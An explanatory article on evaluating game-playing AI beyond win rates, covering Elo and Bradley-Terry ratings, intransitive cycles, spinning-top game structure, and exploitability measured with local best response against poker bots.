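# Evaluating game-playing AI on more than win rate

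## What a win rate measures and what it leaves out

A game-playing AI is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go, poker or StarCraft. Researchers have long used games to test artificial intelligence, partly because games, unlike most tasks, have a clear winner. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in 2015, and language models now play many of the same games. The programs have changed much more than the usual way of judging them, which is to count how often they win or compute a rating from their wins.

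A win rate is enough for many purposes, but it is an average, and two programs with the same average can be very different opponents. Explaining how they differ requires a few terms from game theory, and rock-paper-scissors can illustrate all of them.

### The basic terms

In rock-paper-scissors, two players reveal their choices at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. If the winner scores +1, the loser −1 and each player 0 for a draw, the two scores always add up to zero. This makes it a zero-sum game, like chess, Go and two-player poker.

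An agent is a program that plays the game, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose moves. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used software library for research on games, defines a policy as a function that gives a probability for each legal move in every situation the player can tell apart. A single round of rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy is three probabilities, such as "always rock" (1 for rock and 0 for the others) or "one third each".

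A pool might consist of three agents, each of which always shows the same hand. Their average results against one another make up a payoff table, in which each row gives the score of the agent named on the left.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Every row averages zero. Judged by average score the three agents are equal, although anyone who knows the rules can name the winner of each match between two different agents in advance. (The results form a cycle: each agent beats the next, and the last beats the first.)

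A best response is the policy that does best against one fixed policy. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) describe a simple contest program that plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Against it, always playing rock wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, an average of +0.4 a round. Always playing paper averages −0.4 and always playing scissors averages 0, so always playing rock is the best response. But the best response to always playing rock is always playing paper, and the best response to that is always playing scissors.

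The players stop switching strategies when both play rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. Every policy averages zero against that mixture, so neither player can gain by changing alone. A set of policies with this property, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy guarantees the best possible worst case, which is why many researchers treat it as optimal. But it also averages zero against the program that plays scissors 60% of the time, while "always rock" would average 0.4 a round.

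### What the percentage estimates

An agent's expected score depends on the policies of all the players in the game, including its own. So an agent has no win rate on its own, only a win rate against somebody. Written out, the quantity is

$$W(A) = \sum_j w_j \, P(A \text{ beats } j \mid c)$$

where *j* runs over the opponents, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the share of games against opponent *j*, and *c* stands for the conditions: the version of the rules, the time per move, the map, who moves first. Draws usually count as half a win. A measured win rate is an estimate of W from a limited number of games. With other opponents, other shares or other conditions, it estimates something else.

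Tencent tested JueWu, its agent for the five-a-side video game *Honor of Kings*, first against professional teams and then against top-ranked members of the public. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that JueWu won 40 of 42 matches against the professionals over ten weeks, or 95.2%, with a confidence interval from 83.8% to 99.4%. In five days of public play, it won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%, with an interval less than a tenth of a percentage point wide.

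The second figure is far more precise, but it does not refine the first, because the opponents were different people. It also doesn't show which players caused the 14,767 losses. Players could enter as often as they liked, so the losses could have been spread over thousands of players or come mostly from a few who had found a trick and kept using it. Both figures apply to a version of the game restricted to 40 of the 101 playable characters that existed that October.

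Small samples also make win rates uncertain. For comparison, Ye and colleagues give the results of two earlier agents against professionals. DeepMind's AlphaStar won 10 of 11 StarCraft matches, and OpenAI Five won all 8 of its Dota 2 matches. The confidence interval for eight straight wins runs from 63.1% to 100%, so that record is compatible with an agent that would lose one match in three.

A win rate also leaves out the size of each win or loss. A poker agent that wins one chip in each of nine hands and loses twenty in the tenth wins 90% of its hands but loses an average of 1.1 chips per hand. Poker researchers therefore count chips won or lost, and a payoff table can hold any score that matters in the game.

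### Ratings computed from wins

One weakness of the raw percentage is easy to repair. Beating beginners 80% of the time is a smaller feat than beating champions 60% of the time, and rating systems, as *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it, improve on raw win rates by taking the strength of the opposition into account. The best known is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player gets one number, R, and the expected score of A against B is

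$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A's expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If A is rated 200 points above B, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>), or about 76%. If there are no draws, this is also A's chance of winning. A gap of 400 points gives 91%.

After each game, A's new rating is the old one plus K(S − E<sub>A</sub>), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a chosen constant. With K at 32, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing.

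Behind the formula is an older piece of statistics. In the Bradley-Terry model each player has a positive strength π, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo, also about chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model independently in 1952. Setting π = 10<sup>R/400</sup> gives the Elo formula. The two systems make the same kind of prediction, but people fit them differently. Fitting Bradley-Terry means finding the strengths that make the whole record of games most probable. Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, show that Elo's update takes one step towards the same goal after each game, with K as the step size.

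Elo updates ratings after each game, so the ratings depend on the order of the games. Giving recent games more weight makes some sense for human players, who improve and decline. A frozen program does not change, so the order of its games only adds noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends Bradley-Terry over Elo wherever the full record is available. For Elo, it suggests computing error bars by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the games, recomputing the ratings each time, and reporting the range that holds the middle 95%.

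Both methods rely on the model's main assumption, that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. This is a much stronger assumption than that A should be the favourite. It also means that the fitting ignores who beat whom. Hamilton and colleagues set out the argument that in this model, for a given schedule of games, the players' win totals contain all the information about their strengths. If K beat L, L beat M and M beat K, reversing all three results would leave every player's win total unchanged, and therefore every rating too.

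### Two agents with the same average

A win rate can leave out a lot. In an invented example, agents A and B each play the same number of games against the same three opponents.

| | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A wins | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B wins | 90% | 85% | 5% | 60% |

Elo gives A and B the same rating. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total equals its actual total, and A and B have equal totals against equal opposition. Fitted to these games alone, the model predicts that each of them will beat the first opponent 75% of the time, the second 72.5% and the third 32.5%. These figures are the averages of A's and B's actual win rates against each opponent, and all three are wrong for both agents.

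Which agent is better depends on the task. If each plays one game against each of the three opponents, both can expect 1.8 wins. B is more likely to win at least two of the three games (78% against 65%), but A is more likely to win all three (22% against 4%). If the other side can choose who plays, it will always pick the third opponent, and B will win one game in twenty.

The tie also depends on which opponents are included. Without the third opponent, B averages 87.5%. Adding a second copy of the first opponent raises B's average to 67.5% and leaves A's at 60%, although it provides no new information about either agent. The extra copy also lifts B's Elo rating above A's. Anyone can inflate an agent's Elo rating by adding copies of a player it beats, which Balduzzi and colleagues count among Elo's two main problems.

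A careful user can see the 5% in B's full row, but most published figures give only the average, and even the full row covers only the opponents that somebody thought to include. Users may also need to know things that they can't work out from a 60% win rate. The organiser of a tournament for money would want to know whether a rival who studied A for a month could find a way to beat it every time. A player looking for a training partner would care whether the agent has more than one opening. A games studio might need to know how well an agent plays on a new map, or whether people would tolerate it as a teammate.

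### How researchers judged the famous agents, as of 2021

*AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang et al., 2021) surveys the best-known game-playing agents of the preceding years and gives the evidence for their strength in a short table, reproduced below with the games added.

| Agent | Game | Evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | Earlier versions of AlphaGo |
| Suphx | Mahjong | Above 99.99% of officially ranked human players |
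| Libratus | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Four top human specialists |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Professional teams, including the world champions OG |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Above 99.8% of ranked human players |
| JueWu | Honor of Kings | 95.2% win rate against professional players |

Two of these entries are places in a ranking, one is a win rate, and the other three only name the opposition. The first relies on the inference that AlphaGo Zero is stronger than the strongest human professionals because it beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten them 60–0 in online games. That may well be right, but it follows only if results in Go are transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. The same survey lists every game it covers, including Go, as one where transitivity can fail.

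Yin and colleagues argue that most real games mix a transitive part with an intransitive one, and that in such games a win rate against professionals is "relatively rough", especially after few matches. They call Elo ratings inexact for the same reason. They would like to measure how far an agent is from a Nash equilibrium, which might settle whether any human could ever beat AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. They also doubt that win rate reflects every aspect of an agent, and they consider finding a systematic set of evaluation criteria that suits most games an important open problem.

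The passage is brief and reports no experiment of its own. If anything, it understates the problem, because the average is misleading for A and B even though their results don't require a cycle.

### The further measures

Some of the measures that could fill the gap come from older game theory, and others are recent.

- Population return is an agent's average result against opponents drawn evenly from a pool, so it is a win rate or average score with the choice of opponents made explicit.
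- Within-population exploitability is the most that any agent in a given pool wins from the agent under test.
- Exploitability puts a best response in place of the pool, and is the agent's loss to that opponent compared with what an equilibrium policy would get.
- Robustness is how well results hold up against opponents, positions or conditions that the agent has not met before, and one way to test it is with an adversarial policy, which somebody trains to beat that one agent.
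- Behavioural diversity is the difference between policies in the moves they make or the positions they reach.
- Response diversity is the difference between policies in whom they beat and whom they lose to.
- Trials with people measure how an agent does against human opponents, or as a partner on their side.
- Clone invariance is a test for ranking methods rather than for agents: adding a copy of an agent to the pool should leave the evaluation of the others unchanged.

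A profile is a report that gives an agent's score on each measure separately. Two entries would be enough to distinguish A from B, since both average 60% but A's worst result is 60% and B's is 5%.

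## When strength does not form a single order

A rating ranks every agent from strongest to weakest. No such ranking is correct when the results contain a cycle, and Elo ratings can rank the agents incorrectly even when a clear order exists.

### Transitive, additive and cyclic results

Let *p<sub>ij</sub>* be the chance that agent *i* beats agent *j*, with a draw counting as half a win. A payoff table is transitive if, for any three agents, *p<sub>ij</sub>* > ½ and *p<sub>jk</sub>* > ½ imply *p<sub>ik</sub>* > ½. This definition depends only on which agent is favoured in each pair, not on the size of the advantage.

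Elo ratings need more than this, because they assume that odds multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a win rate *p* are *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero for an even match, positive for the favourite and equally negative for the opponent. Elo assumes that

$$L_{ik} = L_{ij} + L_{jk}$$

for any three agents. A table with this property is additive. Every additive table is transitive, since two positive numbers have a positive sum, but a transitive table need not be additive. Here is a small invented example of each case.

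| Results | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Order by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 67% | 75% | 86% | A, B, C |
| Transitive, not additive | 55% | 95% | 55% | B, A, C |
| Cyclic | 60% | 60% | 40% | Three-way tie |

The middle row is one of a family of examples in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023). A beats each of the others more often than not, so A should come first. But if each agent plays one game against each of the others, B averages 1.40 wins and A only 1.10, because B almost always beats C. When all agents play equal schedules, Elo ranks them by total wins. The fitted ratings therefore give B a 61% chance of beating A, although B loses 55% of their games.

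Even a match that isn't very lopsided can cause this error. If A beats both opponents with probability *g*, and B beats C with probability *d*, then A's total is 2*g* and B's is 1 − *g* + *d*. Elo ranks B first whenever *d* is greater than 3*g* − 1. If *g* is 55%, this happens when B beats C more than 65% of the time. A avoids the error regardless of *d* only if it wins at least two thirds of its games against each opponent.

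Bertrand and colleagues' remedy, which they call a disc rating, is to give each player a second number. Player *i* has a strength *u<sub>i</sub>* and a consistency *v<sub>i</sub>*, and

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A very consistent player reliably beats weaker players and reliably loses to stronger ones. In the example, strengths of 0.93, 0.68 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 0.2, 4 and 1.08, reproduce all three win rates. A is the strongest, but all its matches are close.

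The disc rating can also get the order of a transitive table wrong, as Vadori and Savani (2023) show with a larger table in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*. They instead shrink the large margins until these are hardly bigger than the small ones, compute Elo ratings, and then undo the shrinking to get predictions. They prove that with enough shrinking, the ratings reproduce the order of any transitive table without ties. In the example, A's two narrow wins then count for more than B's one lopsided win. But a 51% result also counts for almost as much as a 95% one, so an error about who is the favourite in a close match distorts the ratings more.

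### Splitting a payoff table in two

If the table isn't additive, it helps to know how far off it is, and where. Balduzzi and colleagues borrow a tool from combinatorial Hodge theory, which splits any flow on a network into a part that runs downhill and a part that goes round in circles. Applied to a table of log-odds for *n* agents, the split is

$$L_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j L_{ij}$$

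Each agent's rating *r<sub>i</sub>* is the average of its row, including a zero for the match against itself. The differences between ratings make up the transitive part of the table. The remainder, *c<sub>ij</sub>*, is the cyclic part. It averages zero along every row, so no rating based on averages can reflect it. Elo fits the table exactly only if *c<sub>ij</sub>* is zero everywhere, which is equivalent to *L<sub>ij</sub>* + *L<sub>jk</sub>* + *L<sub>ki</sub>* = 0 for every three agents.

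Balduzzi and colleagues apply this to seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. Three of the eight programs form a cycle. One AlphaGo version uses a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another uses a policy network, which suggests moves. The value-network version beats the policy-network version 70% of the time, the policy-network version beats Zen about 100% of the time, and Zen beats the value-network version 60% of the time.

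A win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so this calculation uses 99% instead. The value-net version's row contains +0.85 against the policy-net version, −0.41 against Zen and 0 against itself, so its rating is the average, 0.15. The policy-net version gets (−0.85 + 4.60)/3 = 1.25, and Zen gets (0.41 − 4.60)/3 = −1.40.

| Match | Win rate | Log-odds | Rating difference | Cyclic part | Win rate from ratings alone |
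|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value net v. policy net | 70% | 0.85 | −1.10 | 1.95 | 25% |
| Policy net v. Zen | 99% | 4.60 | 2.65 | 1.95 | 93% |
| Zen v. value net | 60% | 0.41 | −1.54 | 1.95 | 18% |

The top-rated program loses 70% of its games against the second, and the second loses 60% of its games against the last. The policy-net version ranks first because of its results against Zen, and it would stay first as long as it beat Zen more than about 78% of the time. But the size of the cyclic part depends on the choice of 99%. It would be 1.40 with 95% and 2.72 with 99.9%.

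The cyclic part measures the departure from additivity, not the presence of cycles, so its name is a little misleading. In the transitive example above, with win rates of 55%, 95% and 55%, the cyclic part is 0.98 on every pair, although the table contains no cycle. In the cyclic example, where each agent beats the next 60% of the time, it is only 0.41. A large cyclic part is a good reason to distrust Elo's predictions, but only the list of favourites shows whether there is a cycle.

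### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues also extend Elo so that it can represent the cyclic part. In the simplest version of multidimensional Elo, or mElo, each agent has a rating *r* and a point (*x*, *y*) in a plane, and

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j\big)$$

The new term changes sign when the two agents swap places, as it must if one agent's gain is the other's loss. It is zero when the two points lie in the same direction from the centre, and for points at a given distance from the centre it is largest when they are at right angles. Three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1.5 give each agent a bonus of 1.5² × sin 120°, or 1.95, against the next. The ratings of the three Go programs lack exactly this bonus, so placing the programs at those points reproduces all three win rates. Games with more complicated cycles may need more planes, and so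 more numbers per agent.

Balduzzi and colleagues fitted both systems to all eight programs, with these results for the three in the cycle.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value net beats policy net | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy net beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value net | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo's predictions favour the wrong program in two of the three matches, while mElo's favour the right one in all three. (The Elo figures differ from those in the earlier table because this fit covers eight programs and matches win totals rather than average log-odds.) Across the whole table, the overall error is 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps between predicted and actual win rates. These errors correspond to typical gaps of about 11 and 5 percentage points per match. The logarithmic loss, which penalises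 confident mistakes most, is 1.41 for Elo and 1.27 for mElo.

These figures make mElo look somewhat better than it is. Eight programs make only 28 pairs, and mElo describes them with 24 numbers where Elo uses eight, so we should expect it to fit more closely. A closer fit does not guarantee better predictions for future games.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, compared the systems on that task. They used eight collections of results, from chess, Go, Renju, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, tennis, and people's votes between chatbots. They first tested whether the Bradley-Terry model, on which Elo is based, fits the data. For most collections, they computed ratings from one part of the games and checked whether adding these to ratings fitted to the rest improved predictions for the rest. If the model were true, the added ratings would not improve the predictions. The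 test rejected the model in all eight collections.

Yet in seven of the eight, the best predictions came from Elo or from close relatives of it that also use a single strength per player. In StarCraft, Elo's average logarithmic loss was 0.571, against 0.583 for a version of mElo and 0.675 for a method that uses only each pair's past results. Predicting even odds for every match would score 0.693. The StarCraft collection has 22,000 players with an average of 39 games each, which is far too few to learn several numbers per player. mElo came first only in Hearthstone, with 27 competitors and over 4,600 games for each, and it lowered the loss only slightly, from 0.690 to 0.685. Even with plenty of data, mElo did not always come first. On the chatbot votes, with 129 chatbots and over 23,000 votes for each, it scored 0.661, slightly worse than the 0.660 of the best single-strength system.

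AI evaluation usually resembles the Hearthstone case. The pools are small, the agents don't change between games, and researchers can often run thousands of games per pair, so they have less reason than a chess website to accept Elo's errors. But Tang and colleagues' rejection of the Bradley-Terry model is not evidence of cycles, because results that are transitive but not additive would fail the same test, as would results from players whose skill changes.

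### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that most games people actually play have a similar pattern of cycling. They hypothesize that if all possible strategies for a game were stacked by strength, with each level as wide as the amount of cycling among its strategies, the stack would look like a spinning top, with a narrow tip at the bottom, a wide body and a narrow stem.

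"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" bases its argument partly on what makes a game enjoyable. Practice has to make players better, which gives the top its height, and there have to be different styles, each good against some and bad against others, which gives it its width. The top narrows at both ends because few styles remain viable near perfect play and few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything.

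Their main theorem shows that enormous cycles must exist in any game that lasts long enough. Suppose each player can send the other *n* bits of information through their moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Then for any table of wins, draws and losses between 2<sup>*n*</sup> players, some set of strategies produces exactly that table. The proof constructs the strategies:

1. Each strategy has a number, and uses its first moves to spell that number out.
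2. It reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. It looks up in the table which of them should win.
4. Both then play to bring that result about, even if it means losing on purpose.

The theorem holds for any table of wins and losses, including one that forms a single cycle through all the strategies. In Go, each player can encode about 1,000 bits in the order in which they fill 180 points on one half of the board. Either player can still resign afterwards, so both results remain possible, and Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 strategies, while ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota 2 allow at least 36,000 bits. The theorem gives only a minimum, since a single round of rock-paper-scissors allows no bits but still has a cycle.

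Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play such strategies. The theorem proves that cycles exist, but not that they matter among reasonable players or become rarer as players get stronger.

Czarnecki and colleagues sort agents into layers with a procedure called Nash clustering. They compute an equilibrium of the game in which each player's move is to choose an agent and the payoff table gives the result. The agents used in that equilibrium form the first cluster. They then remove those agents and repeat. In a transitive table without ties, every cluster contains one agent, whereas rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three. A cluster's position in the sequence measures strength, and its size measures cycling.

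They applied this to nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For all but StarCraft, they generated about 1,000 agents per game from standard search programs, varying how far each looked ahead and the random numbers it used. All nine games showed the spinning-top shape, but several games from the game theory literature did not. In Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, the clusters kept growing as play improved, because a stronger player has to mix more arrangements to stay unpredictable.

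The choice of agents accounts for some of the shape. For the board games, Czarnecki and colleagues added programs that tried to lose, so that the pools would reach the bottom of the spinning top. The StarCraft data come from 900 agents created during AlphaStar's training. None of them tried to lose, but later agents had trained to beat earlier ones, which had never trained against their successors. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the StarCraft result describes AlphaStar's training more than the game itself. The Go result comes from boards with 9 or 16 points instead of the standard 361.

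### Cycles in human play

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, objected that all these strategies came from computers. Programs do not play like people, even when weakened to a human level. So they used over a billion human games from the chess servers Lichess and FICS, sampling 120,000 Lichess games from every month. They kept each game's result and the two players' ratings, so each row of their payoff table represents a band of ratings rather than a single player.

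Both measures of cycling, the size of Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles, were highest in the middle of the rating range and fell towards both ends, as the hypothesis predicts. The peak coincided with the most common ratings, between about 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues conclude that cycles hold people back, because a player who learns to beat one style becomes vulnerable to another and their rating stops rising. That is possible, but new players on Lichess start at 1500, so many ratings would be near there anyway.

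*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports the same spinning-top shape for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from a little over 10,000 human games. It also groups players by rating, but its evidence is much thinner. With 50 rating bands, for example, 10,000 games would average about eight per pair of bands. Where two bands had no games against each other, Li and colleagues used Elo's prediction instead. Elo's predictions never contain cycles, and missing pairings are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players, so the method itself probably narrows both ends of the spinning top.

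Bertrand and colleagues take a rather different view of chess, concluding that both it and StarCraft II are mainly transitive, chess more so. They used 4.7 million Lichess games between players rated 2400 or more and opponents rated 2200 or more, and compared individual people instead of rating bands. They split the payoff table into several components, each either wholly transitive or wholly cyclic, and examined the largest. For chess, this component was transitive when they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. The result for StarCraft II, based on 1.7 million games, was less clearly transitive, though, even when they required 200 games per pair.

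The spinning top predicts little cycling among strong players, the only players Bertrand and colleagues studied, so their result is compatible with more cycling around a rating of 1500. The remaining disagreement is about measurement. In Bertrand and colleagues' data, chess looked more transitive as the number of games per pair went up, which suggests that some apparent cycling comes from too few games. Rating bands make this problem worse, because neighbouring bands are almost evenly matched and a small error can change the favourite. But selecting pairs who play each other very often leaves most of the table empty, which can hide cycles.

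How ordered the AlphaStar agents appear depends on the measure. Czarnecki and colleagues found a spinning-top structure in the agents' results, while Bertrand and colleagues classify the same results as mostly transitive. Vadori and Savani took 20 of the agents and found seven in a clear order at the top, twelve below them in a single cycle, and one that lost to all the others. These findings are compatible because the size of a component depends on how large the advantages are, while a cycle needs only a slight advantage at each step.

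Readers deciding whether to trust a rating may find it more useful to know how often it predicts the right favourite. Vadori and Savani measured this on groups of 50 to 100 agents from Czarnecki and colleagues' tables. Elo was right for 84% of pairs in 4×4 Go, 86% in Connect Four and AlphaStar, and 93% in tic-tac-toe, but only 71% in a small version of Blotto. With six extra numbers per agent, mElo was right for 92% to 99% of pairs in these games.

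### Cycles that are only noise

Luck alone can produce cycles. If three equally strong agents play each other once, the three matches can end in eight ways, and two of those are cycles like rock-paper-scissors. A quarter of such trios will therefore show a cycle. Eight equally strong agents form 56 trios, so on average they will show 14 three-way cycles by chance.

Sampling error can make a cycle appear where none exists. Between two evenly matched agents, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 percentage points after 100 games and 1 point after 2,500. Li and colleagues report a cycle between three agents from successive stages of one training run. Black beat red with probability 0.62, red beat blue with 0.54, and blue beat black with 0.63. (The text names red as the winner of the last match, evidently by mistake.) They played at least 100 games per pair. If the number was close to 100,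 the 0.54 is less than one standard error from an even match. If blue is actually slightly better than red, there is no cycle, and the order from strongest to weakest is blue, black, red.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had enough data to test this directly in *Game Arena*, a platform on which language models play chess, poker and Werewolf against one another. In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. Eight models played 31,472 games. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often each did better than the other, and drew an arrow from the model that did better more often to the other one.

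The arrows from the full set of games contained no cycle, but when the researchers drew random samples of 1,000 games, they found an average of 2.048 cycles per sample. The average fell to 0.047 in random samples as large as the full set, drawn with replacement so that some games repeated and others were left out. So someone who had stopped after 1,000 games would probably have reported that language models form cycles at Werewolf. Some of the models are very close in strength. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 had Elo ratings of 124 and 122, which means Gemini would be expected to win 50.3% of the time.

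Too few games can also hide a real cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 52% of the time. With 101 games per pair, the cycle would show up in about 28% of experiments, hardly more than the 25% in which three equally strong agents would appear to form a cycle by chance. With 2,501 games per pair, the real cycle would show up in 93%.

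## Exploitability as the loss to a best response

Win rates, ratings and cycles all depend on the choice of opponents. Exploitability instead measures an agent's loss to the most damaging opponent the rules allow, one that knows the agent's full policy and plays a best response to it.

### The definition

Let *u<sub>i</sub>*(π) be player *i*'s average score when the players follow the policies π, and let π<sub>−*i*</sub> stand for everyone's policies except *i*'s. By switching to a best response while the others stay as they are, player *i* would gain

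$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi'_i} u_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)$$

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives the two standard ways of combining these gains for *n* players:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi), \qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{n}$$

Both are zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

These formulas score a set of policies, one per player. For a single policy in a two-player zero-sum game, *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines exploitability as how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent wins on average. The value of the game is the opponent's average result when both sides play an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors that value is zero, so a policy's exploitability is the highest average result any opponent can get against it.

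| Policy | Rock's average against it | Paper's average | Scissors' average | Exploitability | NashConv if both players use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the 50/25/25 mix, paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. A player with this mild preference for rock therefore loses a quarter as much to a best response as one who always plays rock.

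The last two columns are easy to confuse when comparing papers. A poker bot that folds every hand has an exploitability of 750 in one paper discussed below and a NashConv of 1,500 in another, and the two figures agree.

### Exact values and lower bounds

Once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is part of the environment, so finding a best response is a single-player problem. In a game without hidden information, a program can start from the final positions and work backwards, choosing the best move at each step. Hidden cards make this harder because the best responder has to make the same choice in all the situations it can't tell apart. It must therefore weight each situation by how often the agent's policy and the deal lead there.

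Computing exploitability exactly generally requires going through the whole game. Researchers have done this for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. The no-limit version has about 10<sup>160</sup> and Go about 10<sup>170</sup>, so nobody can compute a strong agent's exact exploitability in either game.

Anyone can compute a lower bound on an agent's exploitability by measuring how much an opponent wins from it. No opponent can win more on average than a best response does, so if an opponent averages three chips a hand, the agent's exploitability is at least three chips a hand. An agent that loses nothing to an opponent could still be highly exploitable, because that opponent may simply be bad at finding its weaknesses.

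### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap attacker called local best response, or LBR. In two-player no-limit hold'em, each player has two private cards, up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and a player can bet any number of chips they have left. LBR needs access to the bot's policy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand. It plays a hand as follows:

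1. It begins by treating every pair of private cards the bot could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the bot, it looks up how likely the bot was to act that way with each pair, multiplies the old probabilities by these numbers, and rescales them to add up to one.
3. On its own turn, it computes its chance *w* of having the better hand at the end, averaged over the bot's possible cards and all the shared cards still to come.
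4. It values a call at *w* × pot − (1 − *w*) × cost of calling.
5. For each bet size *a* it considers, it computes the probability *f* that the bot would fold, and its chance *w*′ of winning against the hands that would not fold. If it does not have to match an earlier bet, the value is *f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w*′ × (pot + *a*) − (1 − *w*′) × *a*].
6. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

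Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, LBR has a 40% chance of winning, and it can check (pass without betting) or bet 10. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. If the bot folds 60% of its hands to the bet and LBR beats 20% of the rest, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 chips. LBR therefore bluffs because the bot folds slightly too often.

LBR is "local" because it looks only one action ahead and assumes no further betting. Against a bot that always calls, a true best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything whenever it is the favourite. If each player starts the hand with 200 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand), this strategy wins about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR won only 34 because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling restricted it to checking or calling in the first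 two rounds.

### Worse than folding every hand

Lisý and Bowling tested four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They could not test that year's winner, Baby Tartanian8. The table gives LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the usual unit.

| Bot | 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | Highest in any setting |
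|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 | 3,302 |

A bot that folds every hand loses the big blind half the time and the small blind, which is half as large, the rest of the time, so its exploitability is 750. All four bots are more than four times as exploitable, even at the lower end of Act1's confidence interval (3,180).

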